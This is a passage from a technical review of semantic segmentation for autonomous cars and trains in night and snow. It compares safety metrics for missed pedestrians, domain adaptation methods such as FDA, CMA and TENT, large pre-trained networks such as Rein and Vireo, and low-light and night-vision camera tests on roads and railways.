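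*Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) classifies errors more simply, without the tree. It divides the errors on foreground pixels into swaps, where the network assigns another foreground class, and misses, where it assigns background. If person and rider are the foreground in the example above, model A misses 25% of the foreground and model B misses none. For braking, the foreground would be everything the vehicle has to stop for.

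This split has the same weakness as Safe mIoU when people differ in size. In the earlier example of eleven people, the network detected the near one and missed the ten distant ones, yet its IoU was 0.95. If it labelled those ten as road, the safe IoU would still be 0.90.

Safe mIoU also doesn't account for where a person is. Someone in the vehicle's path counts the same as someone behind a fence if both cover the same number of pixels. Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, address this by looking only at errors in the lower middle of the image. They ignore errors along the edges of objects, then search for square windows in which at least half of the pixels are wrong. Of their two example images, the one with 86% of its pixels right fails this test and the one with 84% right passes.

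However, the test can pass an image in which the network misses a distant pedestrian completely, because a pedestrian of 5 by 20 pixels fills only a quarter of the smallest window, which is 20 by 20 pixels. Cheng and colleagues mention that the test could use windows four times as tall as they are wide for thin objects, and a window of 5 by 20 pixels would catch this miss. Two images are also very little evidence that the method separates safe scenes from unsafe ones.

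### Counting missed people

The direct alternative is to count the people a network misses. In *Software architecture for human-centered reliability assessment for neural networks in autonomous driving* (2021), Brüggemann, Chan and colleagues did this at the University of Wuppertal with 50 synthetic street images containing 893 pedestrians. They calculated an IoU for each pedestrian and counted the person as missed if that IoU was at or below a chosen threshold.

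When several people share one patch in the label map, each would get a low IoU even if the patch were perfect, so the team excluded pixels that correctly cover someone else from each person's union. They also used the known distance to each pedestrian to mark three nested areas ahead of a car travelling at up to 50 km/h. These areas extend to the emergency braking distance, the normal braking distance and twice the normal braking distance.

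| Area | Pedestrians | Missed entirely | IoU of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 893 | 244 (27%) | 659 (74%) |
| Up to 50 m ahead | 305 | 15 (5%) | 125 (41%) |
| Up to 25 m ahead | 95 | 1 (1%) | 12 (13%) |
| Up to 12.5 m ahead | 32 | 1 (3%) | 3 (9%) |

The same network scores 83.5% mIoU on Cityscapes. Most of the people it missed entirely were too far away or to the side for this car to reach. A tram at the same speed would need 94 metres to stop, so some misses that don't matter for the car would matter for the tram.

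The threshold affects the miss rate as much as the area does. Within 50 metres, the miss rate is 5% if any overlap is enough and 41% if the IoU has to exceed 50%. The right threshold depends on how large a patch the braking software needs before it reacts, so a tester should set it from that software before looking at the results. The tester should also report false alarms alongside the misses, because a network that labelled the whole image as "person" would have a miss rate of zero.

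This experiment doesn't report results for night or snow separately. IDD-AW could supply them, since its test set has 216 images in low light and 248 in snow. According to its project page, the annotations also distinguish individual objects, so a tester could count the missed people and sort them by height in the image, as a rough stand-in for distance. The released images can't show how long a miss lasts, because the makers kept frames at least three seconds apart, and a car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres in that time.

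### Critical classes on a railway

A rail version of Safe mIoU would need penalties based on what the train does with each label. The table lists suggested penalties for a system that uses segmentation to find both the track and the obstacles on it.

| True class | Predicted class | Likely effect | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Track, trackbed or vegetation | No braking | Full |
| Human | Car or truck | Braking for the wrong reason | Small |
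| On-rail vehicle | Building | Treated as standing beside the track | Full |
| Rail track | Terrain | Danger zone shifts or disappears | Large |
| Rail track | Tram track | None, if the software merges the two | None or small |
| Trackbed | Human | Unnecessary braking | Moderate |

A rail version of Safe mIoU would have to include humans, on-rail vehicles, cars, trucks and the track among its critical classes. Signals and signs belong on the list only if the train reads them by camera. RailSem19 would also have to label buffer stops separately from buildings and stop marking bicycles and motorcycles as void, because no metric can penalise a network for missing void objects.

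The calculation needs only a confusion matrix, so Decker and colleagues could apply such penalties to their existing predictions for the generated night images. A miss rate for people would take more work, because RailSem19 outlines only a few hundred people individually and someone would have to separate the rest by hand.

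## How much of the lost accuracy can be recovered

Training on labelled night and snow images recovers much of the lost accuracy, but each image in ACDC took more than three hours to label. Domain adaptation needs only unlabelled images, which a car or train can record at night. Many early adaptation methods made networks less accurate. More recent ones raise the mIoU on ACDC by about ten points, and some very large pre-trained networks do well at night and in snow without training on ACDC. Nearly all of this evidence comes from IoU scores on road scenes.

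### Early adaptation methods on ACDC

To judge an adaptation method, it helps to know how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

share recovered = (adapted − source) / (trained with labels − source)

In 2021, Sakaridis and colleagues compared eight adaptation methods, all using the same DeepLabv2 network, labelled Cityscapes images and unlabelled ACDC images. The source model, trained only on Cityscapes, had an mIoU of 38.0%, and the version trained on all ACDC labels had 55.3%. Six of the eight methods scored below the source model. The best, FDA, reached 45.7%, recovering 45% of the 17.3-point gap. Training on 100 labelled ACDC images gave 47.1%.

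The table shows the IoU, in percent, for four of the methods.

| Class | Source model | AdaptSegNet | BDL | CRST | FDA | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 43.1 | 38.6 | 28.7 | 39.9 | 47.0 | 51.1 |
| Car | 71.2 | 59.3 | 70.2 | 65.4 | 74.6 | 79.9 |
| Truck | 29.8 | 35.6 | 39.6 | 3.7 | 44.8 | 49.0 |
| Train | 48.4 | 53.9 | 52.7 | 39.6 | 63.3 | 72.2 |
| Traffic sign | 27.7 | 9.7 | 28.7 | 34.1 | 44.9 | 49.5 |
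| Sky | 44.2 | 38.2 | 37.7 | 76.8 | 54.7 | 92.5 |
| mIoU | 38.0 | 33.4 | 37.7 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 55.3 |

BDL is the most worrying case for safety. Its IoU for people is 14 points lower than the source model's, but its mIoU is almost the same, so a developer who compared only the averages would conclude that the adaptation had no effect.

AdaptSegNet is an adversarial method. A second network, the discriminator, estimates whether each label map belongs to a Cityscapes or an ACDC image, and training adjusts the segmentation network until the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two. This is meant to make label maps for dark streets as good as those for clear ones. But the ACDC images have no labels in this setting, so nothing penalises the network for missing a sign if the map still resembles one from Cityscapes. Signs cover so few pixels that a map without them looks nearly the same.

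The two sets of label maps may also differ because the streets themselves differ. If the Cityscapes streets are busier than the ACDC streets, a method that removes the difference between the label maps has to introduce errors.

The ACDC paper doesn't explain why AdaptSegNet's score for signs fell so far, but the results for other classes support this account. Poles fell from 19.7% to 4.3% and traffic lights from 33.0% to 14.9%, while trucks and trains improved. Adversarial training doesn't always have this effect, since CLAN, another adversarial method, raised signs to 40.7%. The ACDC paper also tested every method with its default settings, which the methods' developers had mostly chosen for adapting from computer-generated images to real ones.

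FDA is much simpler. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. FDA takes a Cityscapes image and replaces the strengths of its broadest waves with those from an ACDC image. This changes the overall brightness and colour but leaves the outlines in place, so the original labels still fit. The network still trains on correctly labelled people and signs, which may be why FDA improved accuracy on both. It recovered 79% of the possible gain for signs and about half for people.

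In a second test, the team adapted a separate model to each condition. FDA raised the night score from 30.1% to 37.1% and the snow score from 40.2% to 46.9%. These increases are 46% of the possible gain at night and 40% in snow. The other six methods in this test lowered the snow score by 1.5 to 8.1 points.

Unlabelled night images can also help in snow. GCMA, a method Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool developed for night images in 2019, used Dark Zurich to adapt RefineNet. On ACDC, the adapted network scored 42.9% at night and 53.8% in snow, compared with 29.0% and 43.3% for RefineNet trained only on Cityscapes. Dark Zurich is a night dataset, so part of the gain in snow probably comes from adapting the network to Swiss streets.

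### Self-training with pseudo-labels

Most later methods rely on self-training, in which a network produces its own training labels:

1. A network trained on Cityscapes labels the unlabelled night images.
2. A program keeps the labels in which the network has the most confidence, called pseudo-labels, and ignores the other pixels.
3. The network trains on the pseudo-labels as if they were correct, often together with real Cityscapes labels.
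4. The updated network produces new pseudo-labels, and the cycle repeats.

This can work because a night image usually contains some easy regions. The network may recognise a pedestrian under a street lamp. Training on that example exposes it to the noise and colours of a night image, and it may then recognise pedestrians in slightly darker places.

Many versions use two copies of the network, a teacher that produces the pseudo-labels and a student that trains on them. After each step, the program moves the teacher's parameters θ_T slightly towards the student's parameters θ_S:

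θ_T ← α · θ_T + (1 − α) · θ_S

With α = 0.999, the teacher moves by a thousandth of the difference, so one bad batch of images hardly affects the pseudo-labels.

Self-training can also reinforce a miss. Suppose the network gives a dark coat a 90% probability of being road and 5% of being a person. The pseudo-label is then "road", and training on it pushes the 90% towards 100%. A confidence threshold doesn't filter out this label, because the network's confidence in it is high. If the network has low confidence on most people at night, the threshold also removes them from the training data.

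One remedy is to keep the most confident pixels of each class instead of using one threshold for all classes, but the network must still find some examples of each class. CRST, a self-training method in the 2021 comparison, raised the score for sky from 44% to 77%, but the score for trucks fell from 30% to 4% and the score for bicycles from 36% to 9%.

### Help from a clear view of the same place

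A daytime photograph of the same street can help correct some of these errors. Refign aligns the day and night images pixel by pixel and combines the network's predictions for the two. If the network recognises a wall by day, Refign can use that result for the matching black area in the night image. The daytime photograph does not help with pedestrians, as was also the case in the labelling of Dark Zurich.

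CMA, by Bruggemann and colleagues, uses such pairs to change the features that the network's encoder produces, and leaves the decoder unchanged. It starts from a trained source model and doesn't need the Cityscapes images, so a railway could adapt a purchased network without access to the supplier's training data.

For each pair, a separate matching network shifts the features of the clear image to the viewpoint of the dark one. It also gives each pixel a confidence that the match is right. CMA then divides the picture into a 7 by 7 grid and averages the features in each patch, giving more weight to confident matches. It discards patches whose average confidence is below 0.2. The training loss for a patch is

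L = −ln [ exp(a · p / τ) / (exp(a · p / τ) + Σ exp(a · n / τ)) ]

where a describes the patch in the dark image, p the same patch in the clear image and each n a patch from elsewhere in the dark images. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The loss is small when a resembles p and differs from every n, so the encoder learns to produce similar features for the same place by day and by night. CMA combines this contrastive loss with self-training on the most confident 20% of pixels and with a term that rewards confident predictions.

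The contrastive loss hardly involves distant pedestrians. In a full-size ACDC image, each patch is about 154 by 154 pixels, so a pedestrian of 5 by 20 pixels fills 0.4% of a patch. The matching network should assign low confidence to people, because they aren't in both photographs. Any benefit for pedestrians has to come indirectly, from features that depend less on the light.

The next table gives the IoU, in percent, on the ACDC test set before and after adaptation with CMA.

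| Class | DeepLabv2 | SegFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 21.3 → 54.2 | 60.3 → 67.0 |
| Rider | 12.4 → 31.2 | 34.8 → 45.2 |
| Truck | 25.2 → 40.2 | 61.6 → 68.6 |
| Train | 28.1 → 47.4 | 73.4 → 83.9 |
| Traffic sign | 45.6 → 53.9 | 57.5 → 64.2 |
| Sidewalk | 40.5 → 52.7 | 51.0 → 75.2 |
| mIoU | 39.5 → 50.4 | 59.4 → 69.1 |

With SegFormer, accuracy improves for people, but it improves more for the fixed parts of the scene. The eleven classes for surfaces, buildings, signs and other fixed objects gain 11 points on average, and the eight classes for people and vehicles gain 8. This fits the design, because a matched photograph mostly provides information about things that don't move.

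CMA's 33-point gain for people with DeepLabv2 is less impressive than it looks, because the model started out much weaker on people than the DeepLabv2 of 2021. TENT, a much simpler method, raised the same model's score for people to 55.0%, slightly more than CMA did. TENT rescales the network's features to make its predictions more confident, and it uses no clear photographs. On SegFormer, however, it made no difference on average.

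Methods with similar average accuracy can again differ greatly in how well they segment people. On DeepLabv2, TENT has an mIoU of 49.0% and URMA has 47.2%, but TENT scores 55.0% on people and URMA scores 27.2%.

Bruggemann and colleagues also measured how much each part of CMA contributes on the ACDC validation set. The contrastive loss and its refinements raised the mIoU from 60.1% to 67.2%. The final refinement raised the mIoU by 0.3 points but lowered the IoU for riders from 40.8% to 39.6% and for bicycles from 49.5% to 47.1%. Adding the clear images to self-training without matching them gave at most 61.5%, so the matching contributes to the gain.

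Three other methods in the paper, which do use the labelled Cityscapes images during adaptation, reached 55.4%, 59.1% and 68.0% on the ACDC test set. The first two scored below the unadapted SegFormer, which reached 59.4%. The networks differ in their decoders and training, but adaptation evidently doesn't guarantee a better result than a well-trained source model.

### Adapted networks on unfamiliar streets

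A network adapted to ACDC might work well only on Swiss streets. To check, Bruggemann and colleagues built a test called ACG from 922 images of bad conditions in other public datasets, including 300 taken at night and 276 in snow. They left out images with visibly faulty labels. Some of the night images also show rain or snow, a combination missing from ACDC.

| Method | ACDC, all conditions | ACG night | ACG snow |
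|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 59.3 | 27.7 | 41.1 |
| DAFormer | 55.4 | 21.5 | 33.6 |
| HRDA | 68.0 | 27.1 | 43.3 |
| CMA | 69.1 | 40.0 | 52.2 |

HRDA, the strongest of the three methods that use Cityscapes images during adaptation, is only one point behind CMA on ACDC but 13 points behind on unfamiliar night streets. A network can therefore score well on ACDC and still do poorly at night elsewhere. CMA does best, but its 40% at night is still low. TENT left SegFormer's average on ACDC almost unchanged, so TENT's scores on ACG roughly indicate how a source model would do there. By that estimate, CMA gains about 12 points at night and 11 in snow.

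### Large pre-trained networks

Domain generalisation is stricter than domain adaptation because the developer trains only on Cityscapes, with no images of the new conditions, labelled or not. The most successful recent methods start from a large vision network such as DINOv2, which its developers trained on a huge, varied collection of photographs without segmentation labels. Those photographs almost certainly include dark and snowy scenes, so the conditions are missing only from the segmentation training.

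Rein adapts DINOv2 to segmentation by inserting small trainable parts, with about 3 million parameters in total, between its layers. It keeps DINOv2's own roughly 300 million parameters fixed, which preserves what the network learned from the large image collection.

*Vireo* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists the average mIoU on three sets of real street photographs for networks trained on images from a video game. Retraining all of DINOv2 gave 61.7%, leaving it fixed gave 61.1%, and Rein, which trains a hundredth as many parameters as full retraining, gave 64.3%. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the original pre-training, and Rein adds more to it than full retraining does.

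Vireo adds depth and language to this approach. A second fixed network estimates how far away each part of the scene is, on the theory that darkness changes a street's geometry less than its colours. A third network turns the class names into numerical descriptions, which the segmentation network compares with the image features, so users can also ask for classes that have no labels in the training data.

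According to Chen and colleagues, Rein scores 55.9% at night and 70.6% in snow on ACDC's validation images, and Vireo scores 60.6% and 76.2%. Adding the depth network to Rein accounts for less than one point of the difference in either condition. Most of the gain comes from how Vireo combines depth and language inside the network.

Another way to avoid collecting real night and snow images is to generate synthetic ones. *WeatherDG* (Qian, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write detailed descriptions of streets in bad weather and a diffusion model to turn the descriptions into images. Self-training on these images raised the score on real ACDC images from 19.6% to 38.7% at night and from 49.9% to 59.7% in snow.

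WeatherDG started from a weak model, which scored about 45% over the whole validation set. The SegFormer of Bruggemann and colleagues, also trained only on Cityscapes, scored 56.6%. After additional training, WeatherDG reached 60.2%, only 3.6 points above that unadapted SegFormer. Because gains depend on the starting model, they are a poor basis for choosing between methods from different papers.

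The table lists the scores by condition. For comparison, it includes LiDSeg, the small network that Leta and colleagues trained on ACDC's labels.

| Method | Network | ACDC images used in training | ACDC images used for testing | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | DeepLabv2 | Unlabelled | Test set | 37.1 | 46.9 |
| WeatherDG | HRDA with a SegFormer encoder | None | Validation set | 38.7 | 59.7 |
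| Rein | DINOv2 | None | Validation set | 55.9 | 70.6 |
| Vireo | DINOv2 with a depth network | None | Validation set | 60.6 | 76.2 |
| LiDSeg | Small real-time networks | Labelled | Validation set | 54.9–56.0 | 72.1–73.8 |

Rein does about as well at night as LiDSeg, which was trained on real night labels, and Vireo does better both at night and in snow. This is encouraging for a railway with no labelled night images. But both large networks still score about 15 points lower at night than in snow, a gap nearly as large as LiDSeg's.

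Vireo's size is also a serious obstacle. It processes about 1.5 images per second on a workstation graphics card, so a tram at 50 km/h travels more than nine metres between images. A developer would have to make it much faster or use it to train a smaller network.

### Pedestrians at night in the depth-and-language study

Chen and colleagues report class scores for night on DELIVER, a computer-generated dataset with no snow. Vireo's IoU for pedestrians is 56.4% at night and 64.6% in sunshine. Of four other methods that accept class names, the best scores 32.0% at night and the rest score below 10%.

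On signs, however, Vireo scores lower than SED, one of the other four methods, in all five conditions. At night, Vireo scores 20.8% and SED scores 35.6%. The paper nevertheless describes Vireo as consistently better on this class.

The paper also cites a higher figure for pedestrians, 72.9%, when it discusses small objects in extreme conditions. That figure comes from BDD100K. Sakaridis and colleagues found that only about 13% of that dataset's segmentation images show fog, rain, snow or night, so the figure mostly reflects accuracy in ordinary conditions.

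DELIVER also includes a class for rail tracks, which Cityscapes training doesn't cover. Vireo's IoU for it is between 0% and 0.2% in every condition, and none of the other four methods gets above 0.3%. Rail tracks may be very rare in these scenes, but a railway can't assume that a network trained on road scenes will detect tracks when given the class name.

### A test with a real low-light camera

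A railway or carmaker could use a large network to train a small one, then run only the small one in the vehicle. Kang, Mithun and colleagues (2026) did this for a handheld night camera in *Fieldable Low-Light Multi-Task Perception via Foundation-Model-Assisted Domain Adaptation*. Their method, FAMDA, trains a small student network to label each pixel and estimate its depth.

FAMDA adds a step to self-training. Segment Anything, a large network that outlines objects without naming them, divides each night image into regions. Each whole region then gets the class that the teacher assigned to most of its pixels. This produces cleaner outlines, but it can turn a partial miss into a complete one. If Segment Anything outlines a person of 100 pixels and the teacher labels 45 as person and 55 as road, all 100 become road. If the teacher had labelled 55 as person, all 100 would correctly become person.

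The camera is highly sensitive to visible light and needs no infrared lamp. Kang and colleagues recorded on campus roads, pavements, car parks and dirt roads, partly on foot and partly from a vehicle. In some scenes, most street lamps were off. They used 1,000 unlabelled frames for adaptation and labelled 51 others by hand for the test. The labels cover 13 classes, including people, cars and signs but not trains, trucks or riders.

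The largest FAMDA network scored 55.3% mIoU. DAFormer, the self-training method that FAMDA builds on, scored 52.9% with an encoder of the same size. A version of Segment Anything that also names objects scored 43.9% without adaptation to the night images. The scores come from only 51 frames, so a few of them could account for the 2.4-point difference between FAMDA and DAFormer. The comparison also doesn't include a student network trained only on Cityscapes, so we can't tell how much accuracy the adaptation recovered.

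The speed results are more clearly useful. A medium-sized FAMDA network scored 55.0% while processing 6.3 images per second on a small onboard computer that drew less than 8 watts. At that rate, a tram travelling at 50 km/h moves about 2.2 metres between images.

Some of the camera's advantage may be lost before the image reaches the network. The camera stores brightness in 16 bits, or 65,536 levels, but the network accepts only 8 bits, or 256 levels. Kang and colleagues use a fast conversion, which they acknowledge can discard weak signals in very dark scenes, where a coat may be only slightly brighter or darker than the ground.

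### Night vision on a railway

Another option is to amplify the light before it reaches the image sensor. Ćirić, Pavlović and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Train Operation Obstacle Detection Based on Night Vision System*, tested a camera with an image intensifier on a railway in Serbia. In the intensifier, light releases electrons from a surface, a plate with tiny channels multiplies them, and a phosphor screen turns them into a brighter picture. This lifts a weak signal above the noise of the sensor's electronics, but it can't remove the randomness in the light itself, because the scene still provides only a few photons.

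The program segments images with brightness thresholds, an older method, instead of a trained network. It first looks for the rails and marks an area around them. If a rail appears interrupted, it searches that area for an obstacle and uses the geometry of the ground to estimate how far away the obstacle is. In principle, this can find objects that no training set contains, because anything that covers a rail makes it look interrupted.

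Ćirić and colleagues placed the camera at a rural level crossing where the light meter read 0 lux, with people standing on or near the track as obstacles. The system detected one person between the rails and another on the right-hand rail. It did not report a third person beside the left-hand rail, because that person was outside the marked area. They treat this as correct, but a person beside the track can step onto it, which is why RailSafeNet's danger zones extend up to two metres from the rails.

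These examples show that the camera can make people visible on an unlit line, but they don't give a miss rate. The camera was stationary and the weather was clear, at 18 °C. If snow covered the rails, the program would probably find no track to check. A small drift across one rail could look like an obstacle.

Snow affects other sensors in different ways:

- An image intensifier also amplifies light reflected by snowflakes, so headlights could produce a bright veil in the picture.
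- A thermal camera doesn't need light, and a warm face stands out against cold ground. Thick winter clothing hides much of that warmth, however, and dense snowfall weakens the signal.
- LiDAR loses range and picks up false points from the flakes.
- Radar passes through falling snow more easily, but its picture is usually too coarse to outline a person.

Snow on the lens or cover can degrade all four sensors. These are expectations from physics, and it is still unknown how much segmentation accuracy each sensor would lose on a snowy railway.

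### From better scores to fewer missed people

A network's IoU for people can rise even if it misses as many human pixels as before. CMA raised SegFormer's IoU for people from 60.3% to 67.0%. Suppose that, for every 100 human pixels, the network finds 75 both before and after adaptation, but the number of other pixels it wrongly labels as human falls from 24 to 12. Its IoU would then rise from about 60% to 67%. The adapted network would be better because it would cause fewer unnecessary stops, but it would still miss 25 of every 100 human pixels.

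The opposite is also possible, and the published scores don't show which is true. Neither CMA nor Vireo was published with a count of missed individuals. With SegFormer, CMA raised the score for ACDC's train class by more than ten points, so adaptation can help with trams seen from a car. That result doesn't show whether it helps with a train seen from another train on an unlit line.

CMA looks promising for railways because trains repeatedly pass the same points on the same track. This should make it easier to match a night image with a clear one of the same place than on a road, where cars change lanes. A railway could record images on ordinary journeys, use them to adapt its segmentation network without labels, and spend its annotation budget on labelling test images. If the original network missed 60 of 300 different people in the test and the adapted one missed 30, the difference would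 be unlikely to be due to chance.

The test would still need to include people whom annotators can't see in the dark images. One way would be to have people stand at chosen places on the track, as in the Serbian experiment, and to record each position. The tester would then know where every person is, even when the image is black.
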